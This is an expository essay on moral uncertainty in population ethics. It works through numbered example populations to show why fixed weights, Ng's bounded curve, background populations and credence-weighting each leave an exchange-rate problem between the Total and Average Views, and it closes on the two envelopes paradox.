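# Combining ethical theories by trade-offs, votes and weights, and the exchange rate problem

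## Ethical theories as scales of value, and the exchange rate between them

Many people find more than one ethical theory credible. Someone might think it fairly likely that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, and also fairly likely that what matters is how well people live on average. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. A person's credence in a theory is the probability they give to its being correct. People who pursue several objectives without doubting any of them face a similar difficulty. A health service that allocates doctors' time, for instance, has to trade length of life against quality of life across many patients. In both cases, the decision-maker has several rankings of the same options and can act on only one.

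Sometimes ethical theories rank the options the same way, and nobody needs a method for combining them. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise both the average and the total well-being across all of history. In many other choices, the theories disagree.

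Most methods for those cases begin by writing each theory as a value function, which gives every option a number, higher for better. On the standard account, which *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* sets out, only the order of these numbers and the ratios of the differences between them carry meaning. Temperature scales work the same way. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit alters almost every reading, but the warmer of two days stays the warmer one, and a rise twice as large as another in Celsius is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. Likewise, multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the theory the same. This rescaling causes no trouble when only one theory is being considered.

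Some moral views contain neither a measure of how choiceworthy an option is nor a ranking of options. Makins (2025) gives the Ten Commandments as an example in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. Population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be, offers clearer examples to work with because its two best-known theories are simple formulas.

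### The Total View and the Average View

The Total View, as Greaves and Ord define it, values an outcome by the total well-being of all the people who ever live. The Average View divides that total by the number of people. A life with zero well-being is no better or worse than one with nothing good or bad in it, and a life above zero is worth living. The two views agree whenever the options contain the same number of people, but can disagree when the numbers differ.

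Greaves and Ord illustrate the conflict with two small populations, A and B in the table. C, D and E are additions to their example. Within each population, everyone is assumed to be equally well off.

| Population | People | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| C | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| D | 8 | 39 | 312 |
| E | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The order from best to worst is E, B, C, D, A by total and A, C, D, B, E by average. Each order is the reverse of the other, except that both place C above D, because the two have the same number of people and everyone is one unit worse off in D. No sensible rule would pick D when C is available, but adding D to the list changes which of the other options some rules pick.

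E ranks first by total well-being, which illustrates the most famous objection to the Total View. The view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. However large the happy population's total well-being, enough lives at well-being 1 will exceed it, and 201 such lives outrank A.

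The Average View ranks A above any number of lives at 1, but it implies what Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named the Sadistic Conclusion, on which adding people with negative well-being can be better than adding people with positive well-being, even when those already there are unaffected. If one person is at 100, adding two people at +1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5, so the one bad life is the better addition on the Average View. Arrhenius used these numbers against a compromise between total and average that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed. The compromise scores are about 92 for adding the two people at +1 and 94 for adding the one at −1, so mixing the views did not remove the problem.

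*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), a statement by 29 researchers, holds that a theory may imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate. Some of the 29 distrust intuitions about very large numbers, and others read the proofs in this field as arguments for accepting the conclusion. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) argues that the Average View doesn't avoid the conclusion either when the question is whom to add to people who already exist. If 100 people exist at −10, adding A raises the average to about −7.7 and adding E raises it to 0, so the Average View favours adding E, the thousand lives barely worth living. This argument relies on a wider definition of the conclusion than Parfit's, which compares two whole populations, so anyone who keeps to Parfit's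 wording can still say that the Average View avoids it.

### The impossibility theorems and Eckersley's two claims

An impossibility theorem in population ethics is a proof that no complete and consistent ranking of populations meets every one of a set of plausible conditions. Arrhenius proved that any ranking based on welfare alone, if it meets three modest requirements, implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or a preference for some unequal population over an equal one of the same size and higher average welfare. The proof uses each condition to compare two of a small number of populations, then shows that the comparisons contradict each other. A ranking can easily avoid all three conclusions if it gives up another condition. For example, the maximin rule, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, avoids all three, but it implies that a single slightly negative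 life outweighs any amount of happiness for other people. Sakamoto (2025) describes a class of rankings that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while keeping several standard axioms of welfare economics. If Arrhenius's theorem is right, those rankings must also fail at least one of its conditions.

A natural response to such a result is to look for a better trade-off. Arrhenius notes that people have often understood the whole subject as a search for the right way to weigh average against total welfare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, traces the theorems to the same source, a conflict between maximising total well-being, maximising average well-being and avoiding suffering. Eckersley was writing about machines and rule-bound bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The paper discusses five responses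 to the theorems, including the search for a better trade-off, which it calls "theory normalization". Eckersley rejects this response in two short paragraphs.

The simplest trade-off is a linear exchange rate, which always counts a unit of one objective as equal to a fixed number of units of another. Eckersley objects that linear rates between a total and an average "do not make conceptual sense", and that it is easy to find cases in which one completely outweighs the other. One example, given in a footnote, is a weighting that seems reasonable for the world's present population. If new technology then allowed a much larger population, average well-being might quickly cease to have any meaningful effect on which outcome ranks best.

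Eckersley then lists more complicated strategies. One is to write down "convex tradeoffs", for which the paper cites Ng. Others are to imagine a parliament in which ethical theories and objectives vote against each other, to weigh them probabilistically, or to combine them with a function like softmin. Softmin is a smooth version of the minimum that gives priority to the lowest score but still responds to gains in the others.

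Eckersley makes two claims about the listed approaches in one sentence. The exchange rate claim is that "all of these approaches contain a version of the exchange rate problem", and the impossibility claim is that none of them escapes the impossibility results. The paper gives an example only for the impossibility claim, and it covers one sort of scheme. In that example, any unbounded non-linear weighting of total utility that always increases will eventually lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. The paper gives no scheme-by-scheme argument for the exchange rate claim beyond the linear case.

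The impossibility claim and the exchange rate claim are separate, and the truth of one does not settle the other. The Total View implies the Repugnant Conclusion even though a single theory needs no exchange rate, so a rate that everybody accepted would not answer the impossibility claim. The claims also need different tests. A theorem about complete rankings holds for all of them, however someone arrived at them, so applying it to a scheme requires knowing only what kind of output the scheme produces. Testing the exchange rate claim requires examining how the scheme works to find where it uses a rate.

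The impossibility theorem uses Arrhenius's version of the Sadistic Conclusion, which is weaker than Eckersley's informal one. Eckersley's version says that for any sufficiently large group of people with positive welfare, adding some small number of horribly tortured people would be better than adding the group. Arrhenius's version requires only that adding some people with negative welfare be better than adding some people with positive welfare. A ranking could imply Arrhenius's version without implying Eckersley's, so the difference matters for the impossibility claim.

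### One choice, three winners

Suppose the choice is among A, B and C, and someone wants both views to have a say. The simplest combined score is

score = total + *k* × average,

where *k* is the exchange rate: one unit of average well-being counts as much as *k* units of total well-being. A then scores 200 + 50*k*, B scores 400 + 25*k* and C scores 320 + 40*k*. B beats C as long as 15*k* is less than 80, which means *k* below about 5.33. C beats A as long as 10*k* is less than 120, which means *k* below 12. So B wins for *k* below 5.33, C wins between 5.33 and 12, and A wins above 12.

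| Exchange rate *k* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 425 | 360 | B |
| 8 | 600 | 600 | 640 | C |
| 20 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,120 | A |

Each of the three options wins at some rate, and the two views do not supply one. A rate of 1 can look like the neutral choice, since it just adds up the numbers as they stand. Greaves and Ord show what is wrong with that. For a person with credence one half in each view, the naive calculation of B's advantage over A is ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200), or 87.5, and B wins. But one might just as well write the Average View with 50 million for A and 25 million for B. The order is the same, and so are all the ratios of differences, so a defender of the Average View has no ground for preferring either set of numbers. B's advantage is now about minus 12.5 million, and A wins. Multiplying the Average View's numbers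 by a million has the same effect as multiplying *k* by a million. (Adding a constant to them is harmless, because it raises every option's score equally.)

These two views have no built-in exchange rate, even though both deal in the same well-being. Giving everyone in A one more unit raises the average by 1 and the total by 4. Doing the same in B raises the average by 1 and the total by 16, so the supposed rate is 4 in one population and 16 in the other. Setting *k* to the number of people in each population doesn't help, because the total plus the headcount times the average is twice the total, and the Average View then has no effect on the ranking.

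### Undefined, arbitrary or swamping

Philosophers' complaints about exchange rates between ethical theories can be quite different, and resolving one may not help with another.

Some hold that the rate is undefined. Makins calls this the Reference Problem: theories may have different conceptions of what makes an option worth choosing, none of them can be translated into the others' terms using its own content, and there is no further theory for converting the units. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither contains a rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of the two no value. Averaging the numbers they assign would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

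This complaint looks weaker for the Total and Average Views than Eckersley's remark about conceptual sense suggests. The total is the average times the number of people, so the combined score equals the average times (number of people + *k*), which makes *k* a number of people. Using a rate of 8 means scoring every population as if it had eight extra members living at its average level. That may be a strange thing to care about, but it gives the sum a definite interpretation.

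The objection that the rate is arbitrary still stands, because neither view gives a reason to choose eight phantom members over eight million. Makins calls this the Scale Problem, and it can arise even between theories that agree completely about the nature of value. For example, someone may be certain that the worse off should get extra weight when scarce healthcare is allocated, and unsure only how much. Each possible weighting is then a rival theory, with numbers that can be freely rescaled. Several philosophers have proposed ways to fix the rate from outside the theories, such as matching them where their contents overlap or giving each the same spread of values. If one of these succeeded, the rate would no longer be arbitrary.

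Swamping could still occur. Suppose there is a convincing reason to set *k* at 8, so that C wins. Multiplying the number of people in A, B and C by 1,000, without changing anyone's well-being, multiplies the totals by 1,000 but leaves the averages the same. The thresholds therefore rise from 5.33 and 12 to about 5,333 and 12,000. At a rate of 8, B now wins by a wide margin, and the Average View has practically no influence, because eight phantom members matter far less in a population of 4,000 than in a population of four. This is the situation in Eckersley's footnote. No constant *k* prevents it, because a constant large enough to give the Average View influence over the bigger populations would let it dominate in the smaller ones.

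A large option can have the same effect on a small choice. If E is added to the original list of A, B and C, it scores 1,008 at a rate of 8, against C's 640. E wins at every rate below about 16.3 and A wins at every rate above it, so C, the compromise, no longer wins at any rate.

Greaves and Ord derive the general pattern by adding one person whose life is worth living but below the average. The gain on the Total View is the same at any population size, while the loss on the Average View shrinks towards zero as the population grows. For example, adding one person at 25 to *n* people at 50 raises the total by 25 and lowers the average by 25/(*n* + 1), so the score improves unless the exchange rate *k* is at least *n* + 1. At a rate of 8, the addition therefore lowers the score when there are four people and raises it when there are eight billion. Greaves and Ord remark that this reverses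 a common intuition, on which such additions improve a small population and make a large one worse.

Swamping may not always be a fault. Makins describes it as a result of something many people want, sensitivity to how much is at stake on each theory. A person who thinks that a choice affecting a thousand times as many people is far more important on the Total View, but no more important on the Average View, has some reason to let the Total View count for more. Eckersley's objection is strongest against someone who picked *k* because it gave a sensible balance in one situation and expected that balance to last.

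## Setting fixed weights or curved trade-offs between objectives

At *k* = 8, the fixed-weight rule picks C from A, B and C, but it switches to B when every population is a thousand times larger. The rule's other form shows how someone might repair it. With *n* for the number of people,

score = average × (*n* + *k*).

The rule multiplies each population's average by a number that depends only on the population's size, *n*. In large populations that number is practically *n* itself, which is the multiplier the Total View uses.

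This multiplier has no upper limit, so fixed weights lead to the Repugnant Conclusion for every value of *k*. At *k* = 8, it takes 593 lives at well-being 1 to outrank A, compared with 201 on the Total View. A larger *k* raises this number, but it is always finite. Including the average in the score also brings in the Average View's worst feature, which is that it can rank adding a person with negative well-being above adding people with positive well-being. In Arrhenius's case of one person at 100, the score at *k* = 8 is 495 after adding one person at −1 and only 374 after adding two people at +1.

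Choosing a new *k* whenever the population changes doesn't help compare a small population with a large one. A more promising repair is to keep a single rule and let the multiplier grow with *n* in some other way.

### Ng's Theory X′

Eckersley's example of "convex tradeoffs" is a rule of this kind. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, called it Theory X′. It replaces *n* + *k* with a curve, *g*(*n*):

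score = average × *g*(*n*).

The curve *g*(*n*) rises with each added person, but by less each time, and levels off below some ceiling. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, identify Theory X′ with the simpler of two "variable value" views, a family that Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983. The rule would be the Total View if *g*(*n*) were *n*, and the Average View if *g*(*n*) were constant. Because the curve starts out nearly straight and ends up nearly flat, the rule resembles the Total View for small populations and the Average View for large ones.

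The word "convex" can be misleading here. A convex combination of two scores is a weighted average with positive weights that add up to one, so it is a fixed-weight rule. Ng's curve is concave in numbers, which means it gets flatter as it rises. The word does fit a graph with the number of people on one axis and their average well-being on the other, where a line through equally good populations bows towards the origin. Economists call such lines convex. On the Total View, the line falls towards zero as the population grows, so enough extra people can make up for any fall in the average that leaves lives worth living. On Ng's theory, the line flattens out above zero, and no number of extra people can make up for a fall below that level.

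Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the common thought that adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many, even apart from the effects on those already alive. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka supports this with the example of endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to save because there are so few. Sider adds a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve, both at welfare level 100, could create a hundred people at 99 without any loss to themselves. The Average View counts this as worse, because the average falls to about 99. It counts as better if the curve relating value to population size is still rising steeply at two people.

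Ng arrived at the curve differently, by arguing that Parfit's "Theory X" does not exist. Parfit had been looking for a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and several other problems, but Ng argued that two of its requirements already imply that conclusion. One is Mere Addition, the principle that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes things worse. The other is that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Theory X′ meets all of Parfit's requirements except Mere Addition, and Ng thought it violated Mere Addition only in cases where that principle is less compelling.

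But Ng did not recommend Theory X′ as the impartial standard. Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and held that impartial comparisons about future generations should use the total, though people might still choose to be partial where their own interests were affected. In a passage that the blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* quotes, Ng suggests that people recoil from the conclusion because they can't grasp large numbers or because of "misplaced partiality".

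### The exchange rate inside the curve

Many curves fit the description. A convenient one is *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *m*), where *m* is some positive number. It climbs towards 1 and gets halfway there when *n* equals *m*. The score is then

score = total/(*n* + *m*),

which is the average the population would have if *m* extra people joined it, all at well-being zero. The fixed-weight rule added *k* phantom members living at the average level. This one adds *m* phantoms whose lives are neither good nor bad.

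| *m* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 35.6 | A |
| 10 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 17.8 | C |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | B |

A wins when *m* is below about 2.67, C wins between 2.67 and 24, and B wins above 24. So all three options can still win, and the two views give no more guidance about *m* than about *k*.

The curve handles E, the thousand lives at 1, better than fixed weights do. Once E is on the list, C cannot win at any *k* under fixed weights, but under the curve it still wins for every *m* between 2.67 and 24. E wins only when *m* is above 640.

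An example from Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most* shows what *m* controls. The choice is between *n* people at well-being level 100 and twice as many at 75. The smaller population has more well-being per person, and the larger one has more in total. On this curve, the smaller population is better exactly when *n* is greater than *m*. If *m* is 10, a population of five at 100 is worse than one of ten at 75, but a population of twenty at 100 is better than one of forty at 75. Parfit's late work treated both kinds of benefit as important, but Beard and Kaczmarek report that he gave no argument for any particular trade-off in this case and suggested in a draft that there might be no precise one.

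The rate can be calculated for any curve. Raising the average by one unit adds *g*(*n*) to the score. Adding one person at the average level adds roughly the average times *g*′(*n*), where *g*′(*n*) is the slope of the curve at that point. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of extra people who count for as much as one unit of average well-being:

local rate = *g*(*n*) / (average × *g*′(*n*)).

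For *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *m*), the rate is *n*(*n* + *m*)/(average × *m*). The table gives the rate for C, which has eight people at 40, and for a population of 8,000 at the same level.

| Rule | Rate with 8 people | Rate with 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | 0.2 | 200 |
| Fixed weight, *k* = 8 | 0.4 | 200.2 |
| Curve, *m* = 10 | 0.36 | 160,200 |

With eight people, the fixed weight and the curve strike almost the same balance. With 8,000, the fixed weight is practically identical to the Total View, while the curve treats a unit of average well-being as worth about 800 times as many people as the Total View does. If A, B and C all grow a thousandfold, their scores on the curve at *m* = 10 are 49.9, 25.0 and 40.0, so A wins. Swamping still happens, but here the average swamps the total. C stays first only if *m* lies between about 2,667 and 24,000. Eckersley's exchange rate claim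 therefore holds for curves of this sort, both because the verdict depends on a number that neither view specifies and because a number that suits one scale fails at another.

Some curves do give the same ranking at every scale. If the multiplier is the square root of *n*, A and B both score 100 and C scores about 113. Making every population a thousand times larger multiplies all the scores by about 32, so C still wins, as it would if the populations were scaled by any other factor. The only increasing multipliers with this property are powers of *n*. These grow without limit, which leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the square root, for example, 10,001 lives at welfare level 1 outrank A. The only rule of Ng's form that gives the same ranking at every scale and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is the Average View.

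The missing *m* is more troubling for some uses of the curve than for others. Someone who is torn between the Total and Average Views and wants a compromise has nowhere to get *m* from. But Hurka's proposal can also be read as a separate theory, on which the number of people matters less as populations grow. Someone who believes that theory isn't converting between two others, so they can treat *m* as a moral question and settle it by thinking about cases, as people do with other parts of a theory.

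### What the ceiling gains and costs

At *m* = 10, a population whose members all have well-being 1 never scores above 1, however large it is. So no number of lives barely worth living can outrank A, which scores 14.3.

The protection is weaker at other settings. At *m* = 1,000, A scores only 0.199, and 249 lives at 1 are enough to outrank it. The ceiling guarantees only that some happy populations are safe, and at this setting those are the ones with at least 21 people at 50. That is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as philosophers define it, since the conclusion is a claim about every happy population. It may not satisfy someone who is horrified that A is outranked.

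The drawbacks appear when people join a population that is already large and happy. Suppose 1,000 people live at 50, and *m* is 10. Adding ten people at −50, whose lives are terrible, gives a score of 48.5. Adding 1,000 people at +1 gives 25.4. Adding the ten terrible lives is therefore better by this measure, an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. An extra person raises the score only if their well-being is higher than the current score. The score starts at 49.5, so each person at +1 lowers it slightly, and a thousand of them lower it more than ten people at −50 do.

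Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, uses the same arithmetic to raise an objection about creating a hermit who will have a good life and never affect anybody. At *m* = 10, adding a hermit at 30 makes the world worse if 1,000 ancient Egyptians lived at 50, but better if they lived at 10. It seems absurd to have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to create the hermit. Hudson concluded that compromises between the two views are no improvement on either. Sider agrees that the case defeats Hurka's version but denies that it defeats every compromise.

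The curve also gives suffering less weight as the population grows. Adding one person at −50 to A lowers the score by 4.3, but adding the same person to a million people at 50 lowers it by about 0.0001. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit thought the badness of such a life should never diminish with numbers. Applying the curve only to good lives would respect that view. But then, oddly, a very good world with a tiny share of miserable lives would get worse as it grew, and eventually become very bad, even if the share stayed the same. Parfit responded by rejecting any limit on the value of additional good lives.

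A low ceiling can also favour the few over the many. In the passage on misplaced partiality, Ng compares a world containing a single being with 100 billion units of well-being to a world of a billion people with 200 units each. The second world has twice the total, but at *m* = 10 the single being scores about 9 billion and the billion people score about 200. The billion people score higher only if *m* is about a billion.

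### Weights with no ceiling

Eckersley remarks that any unbounded, increasing weight on total utility eventually leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Read literally, this is true, but the weight need not be unbounded. A score that depends only on the total and always rises with it ranks populations exactly as the total does, whether or not the score has an upper limit. For example, the weight total/(total + 100) never reaches 1, but it still ranks E (0.91) above A (0.67).

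A ceiling on the weight matters when the score is a weighted total plus some multiple of the average. If the weight is unbounded, enough lives at 1 can overtake any happy population, whereas a bounded weight keeps a population that is happy enough ahead. A rule of Ng's form avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if its curve is bounded, a result that Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, trace to earlier work by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson.

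The discussion-paper version, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), contains a short proof. If the curve has no ceiling, a large enough population with lives barely worth living can outscore any happy population, because *g*(*n*) grows without limit. If the curve has a ceiling, *g*(*n*) is already close to it for a large enough happy population. An even larger population then has only a slightly higher multiplier, which can't make up for lives that are many times worse.

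The population needed to reach Eckersley's "eventually" can be very large. Suppose the multiplier is the natural logarithm of *n* + 1, which rises forever but extremely slowly. The number of lives at 1 needed to outrank A is then 5 to the power of 50, or about 9 × 10³⁴. A number that large might reassure someone who only wants a rule for populations that could actually exist, but it will not reassure someone who objects to the Repugnant Conclusion in principle.

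A rule can also avoid the conclusion without a ceiling by first subtracting a positive reference level from everyone's well-being. If the level is 10, a life at 1 counts as −9, and adding more such lives never helps, however steeply the multiplier rises. Critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person is above or below a fixed level, is the version with a straight-line multiplier. Eckersley's remark does not cover these rules, because they do not apply the weight to total utility.

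Subtracting a reference level does not remove the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that every rule in this wider family that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it has what they call the limit property. Roughly, a rule has this property if adding a group of fixed size to a population of equally well-off people makes almost no difference to how good the whole is once that population is large enough. Arrhenius had already derived the Sadistic Conclusion for one particular shape of curve. The new theorem covers every bounded shape and every positive reference level, so anyone who accepts the limit property cannot avoid both conclusions by choosing a different curve.

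Sider's own example, "geometrism", escapes because it lacks that property. It lines up everyone with a life worth living from best off to worst off. The best-off person's well-being counts in full, the next person's is divided by some number *r* greater than 1, the next by *r*², and so on. People with negative lives form a separate line that starts with the worst off. Adding a good life always improves the score, so adding Hudson's hermit is good whatever happened in Egypt, and the shrinking weights still prevent the Repugnant Conclusion. But the theory favours the best off. At *r* = 1.1, two people at 50 score 95.5, while one person at 98 and another at 0 score 98, so the unequal pair ranks higher despite having less total well-being. Sider did not endorse the theory, partly because of its extreme results about distribution. Geometrism also still depends on an exchange rate, since A ranks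 first at *r* = 2, C at 1.1 and B at 1.01.

### Setting the curve by a judgement about one life

One reasonable way to set *m* is to use a moral judgement about a clear case. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) try this in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* and find that it moves the curve most of the way to the Total View.

They ask readers to imagine that humanity has a vast future in which most people live far better than a happy professor in a rich country does today. They then ask whether adding one more such professor, with no effect on anybody else, would make history worse. They expect most people to say no. But the professor's wellbeing would be well below the average for all of history, so the curve matches that answer only if it still rises steeply enough at that enormous population size for the gain in numbers to make up for the lower average.

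The curve *n*/(*n* + *m*) shows how demanding this is. Suppose history contains 10 trillion people who are on average ten times as well off as the professor. Adding a person does no harm only if their well-being is at least as high as the present score, so adding the professor does no harm only if *m* is at least 90 trillion. At that value, 10 trillion people at well-being 1 outrank 10 billion people at any level up to about 900, compared with 1,000 on the Total View. The Average View, which was supposed to restrain the total, therefore has almost no influence at present population sizes.

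Other curves have the same problem. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, an earlier working paper by Spears and Stefánsson (2021), argues that under the same assumptions any concave curve will favour 10 trillion lives at a given level over 10 billion lives about ten times as good. The paper also works through a multiplier that is a power of the population size, *n*. If history contains 2 trillion people, on average three times as well off as the professor, the power must be at least 0.67. About 32 million people at 0.1 then outrank 1,000 people at 100. Under the Total View, just over a million would be enough, so the curve does give less weight to numbers here, though hardly enough less to satisfy someone who finds the Total View's verdict repugnant.

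This argument depends on the judgement about the professor. A defender of the curve could reject that judgement and accept that, in a sufficiently wonderful history, a merely very good life is a slight loss. Spears and Stefánsson regard that position as strikingly anti-natalist. They are arguing against someone who rejects the Total View because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion and who expects a curve to do better. They don't themselves hold that a theory must avoid that conclusion.

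### People whom the choice does not affect

The running case treats A, B and C as complete populations, as if nobody else had ever lived. Real choices don't affect most people, including everyone who has already died. Tarsney and Thomas call these unaffected people the background population, and show that a large one changes how the curve behaves.

Suppose the background consists of a million people with average well-being *c*, and the choice is whether to add A, B or C to them. On the curve *n*/(*n* + *m*), adding a group changes the score by

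(group's total − group's size × present score) / (new number of people + *m*).

With this many people in the background, the denominator is almost the same for all three groups, and the present score is almost exactly *c*. The ranking therefore depends on each group's total minus *c* for every member. Critical-level utilitarianism gives the same ranking when the critical level is the background's average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the Average View and all variable value views with a bounded curve come to agree with it as the background grows.

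In the running case, B wins if *c* is below 10, C wins if it is between 10 and 30, and A wins if it is above 30. Changing *m* from 1 to 100 makes practically no difference, because 100 phantoms are few compared with a million real people. The exchange rate now depends almost entirely on the lives of people whom the choice doesn't affect, rather than on the carefully chosen *m*. Hudson's objection about the Egyptians therefore applies to almost every decision.

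The background population also defeats much of the curve's purpose. Critical-level utilitarianism is additive, so doubling a group of equally well-off people doubles what it contributes. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, we can either raise 10 billion people from well-being 1 to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, raising the existing people is better on the Average View, however many new people we could create. But with a far larger background population that also averages 1, each new person counts for 0.5 and raising the original group counts for 10 billion, so creating more than 20 billion new people is better. Tarsney and Thomas therefore think that arguments for preventing human extinction that rest on the huge number of future people may succeed even for those who reject additive theories.

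There is no general threshold for how large the background must be, because a curve can stay close to a straight line for as long as its designer likes. A curve with *m* at 90 trillion would need a far larger background than one with *m* at 10. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, once past people, animals and possible life elsewhere are included. A defender of the curve could reply that the score should count only people who will live in the future, and Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that versions of the Average View with this restriction challenge their argument. A drawback of the restriction is that the ranking of two possible histories could change simply because time had passed.

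## Weighting each theory by its probability

Someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right can also use their credence in each theory, meaning how likely they think it is to be right. The usual approach is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People lock their bicycles even when theft is unlikely, because losing a bicycle is much worse than having to lock it. The rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness" (MEC) extends this reasoning to ethical theories. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To find its expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies the value each theory gives the option by the credence in that theory, then adds the results. Under MEC, one should choose the option with the highest total.

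The rule's main attraction is that it weighs the stakes as well as the probability of each theory. Suppose someone has 60% credence in theories that rank option A slightly above option B, and 40% in theories that rank A vastly below B. As Greaves and Ord point out, MEC can then favour B, just as a cautious person insures a house that probably won't burn down. But "slightly" and "vastly" only make sense here if the theories share a scale.

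### Credence multiplied by scale

Credences might seem to supply the missing exchange rate, but they don't. Let *p* be the credence in the Average View, with the rest in the Total View. Multiplying the Average View's numbers by a positive constant *s* leaves the view the same, so the expected score of a population is

(1 − *p*) × total + *p* × *s* × average.

Dividing by 1 − *p*, which doesn't affect the ranking, turns this into the fixed-weight rule, with

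*k* = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

A theory's effective weight is therefore its credence multiplied by its scale. For three values of *s*, the table gives the credence in the Average View at which each of A, B and C wins.

| Scale *s* | B wins | C wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 84% | 84% to 92% | above 92% |
| 8 | below 40% | 40% to 60% | above 60% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0005% | 0.0005% to 0.0012% | above 0.0012% |

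With real population sizes, the effect is extreme. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. At a scale of 1, MEC recommends the policy to anyone who is less than about 99.99999999% confident in the Average View. Hedden thinks this is crazy. He also thinks no other scale would help, because each view would still swamp the other at some population sizes.

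### The two envelopes problem

The missing scale also produces a paradox like an old puzzle involving two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and the other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours. On average it should then hold 1.25 times as much, so you should swap. But after swapping, by the same reasoning, you should swap back.

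In the moral version, someone gives even odds to two views, one on which a chicken's welfare counts 0.01 times as much as a human's and one on which it counts equally. If a human counts as 1, the expected value of a chicken is the average of 0.01 and 1, which is 0.505. But if a chicken counts as 1, a human counts as either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human. Helping ten chickens is therefore better than helping one human on the first calculation, but worse on the second.

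The two calculations use the same credences and moral views, but different scales for the view that discounts chickens. That view values a human at 1 when the human unit is fixed and at 100 when the chicken unit is fixed, so fixing the chicken unit gives the view a hundred times as much weight. Scales in between give answers in between. For example, if the discounting view values a human at 10 and a chicken at 0.1, the combined value of a chicken is a tenth that of a human.

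The money puzzle can be solved because money is a common unit. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose £10, so it makes no difference on average. Reducing Suffering's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that the moral version can be solved in the same way when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose happiness is a certain kind of brain activity, which scientists have measured in humans but not in elephants. If two elephants are equally likely to have half as much of it as one human or twice as much, the expected amount is 1.25 times the human's, and the paradox disappears. But if people disagree about how much the activity matters in different brains, there is nothing to measure. The essay therefore warns against averaging moral weights at all, and recommends imagining a parliament in which each view has a faction.

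One reply is that most of the uncertainty about animals is factual. People know from their own experience what suffering is, but they don't know how much of it chickens feel. That would justify fixing the human unit and accepting 0.505. It also avoids the chicken unit, in which the expected value of a human becomes infinite if chickens might not count at all. The reply seems reasonable for someone who is sure what makes human experience matter and unsure only whether chickens have it. But it doesn't cover someone who is unsure whether pleasure or the satisfaction of desires matters more in humans, because that person has two possible human units and faces the same paradox between them.

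Another option is to use the median instead of the average. A contributor to the online discussion *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything except expectational utilitarianism?* notes that this avoids the paradox, because inverting every ratio also inverts the median. With only two theories, though, the median follows the more probable one, however much is at stake on the other. If the two are equally probable, the median could be anything from 0.01 to 1.

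### Matching theories where they overlap

If theories don't come with a common scale, perhaps their contents can provide one. This is easiest when the theories differ in only one respect. Greaves and Ord give the example of the Total View and a view on which only people who already exist count. Both value a year of good health for someone alive today, so it is natural to give that year the same value on each. MacAskill and colleagues add that people make such comparisons all the time. For instance, someone can say that eating meat is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they don't.

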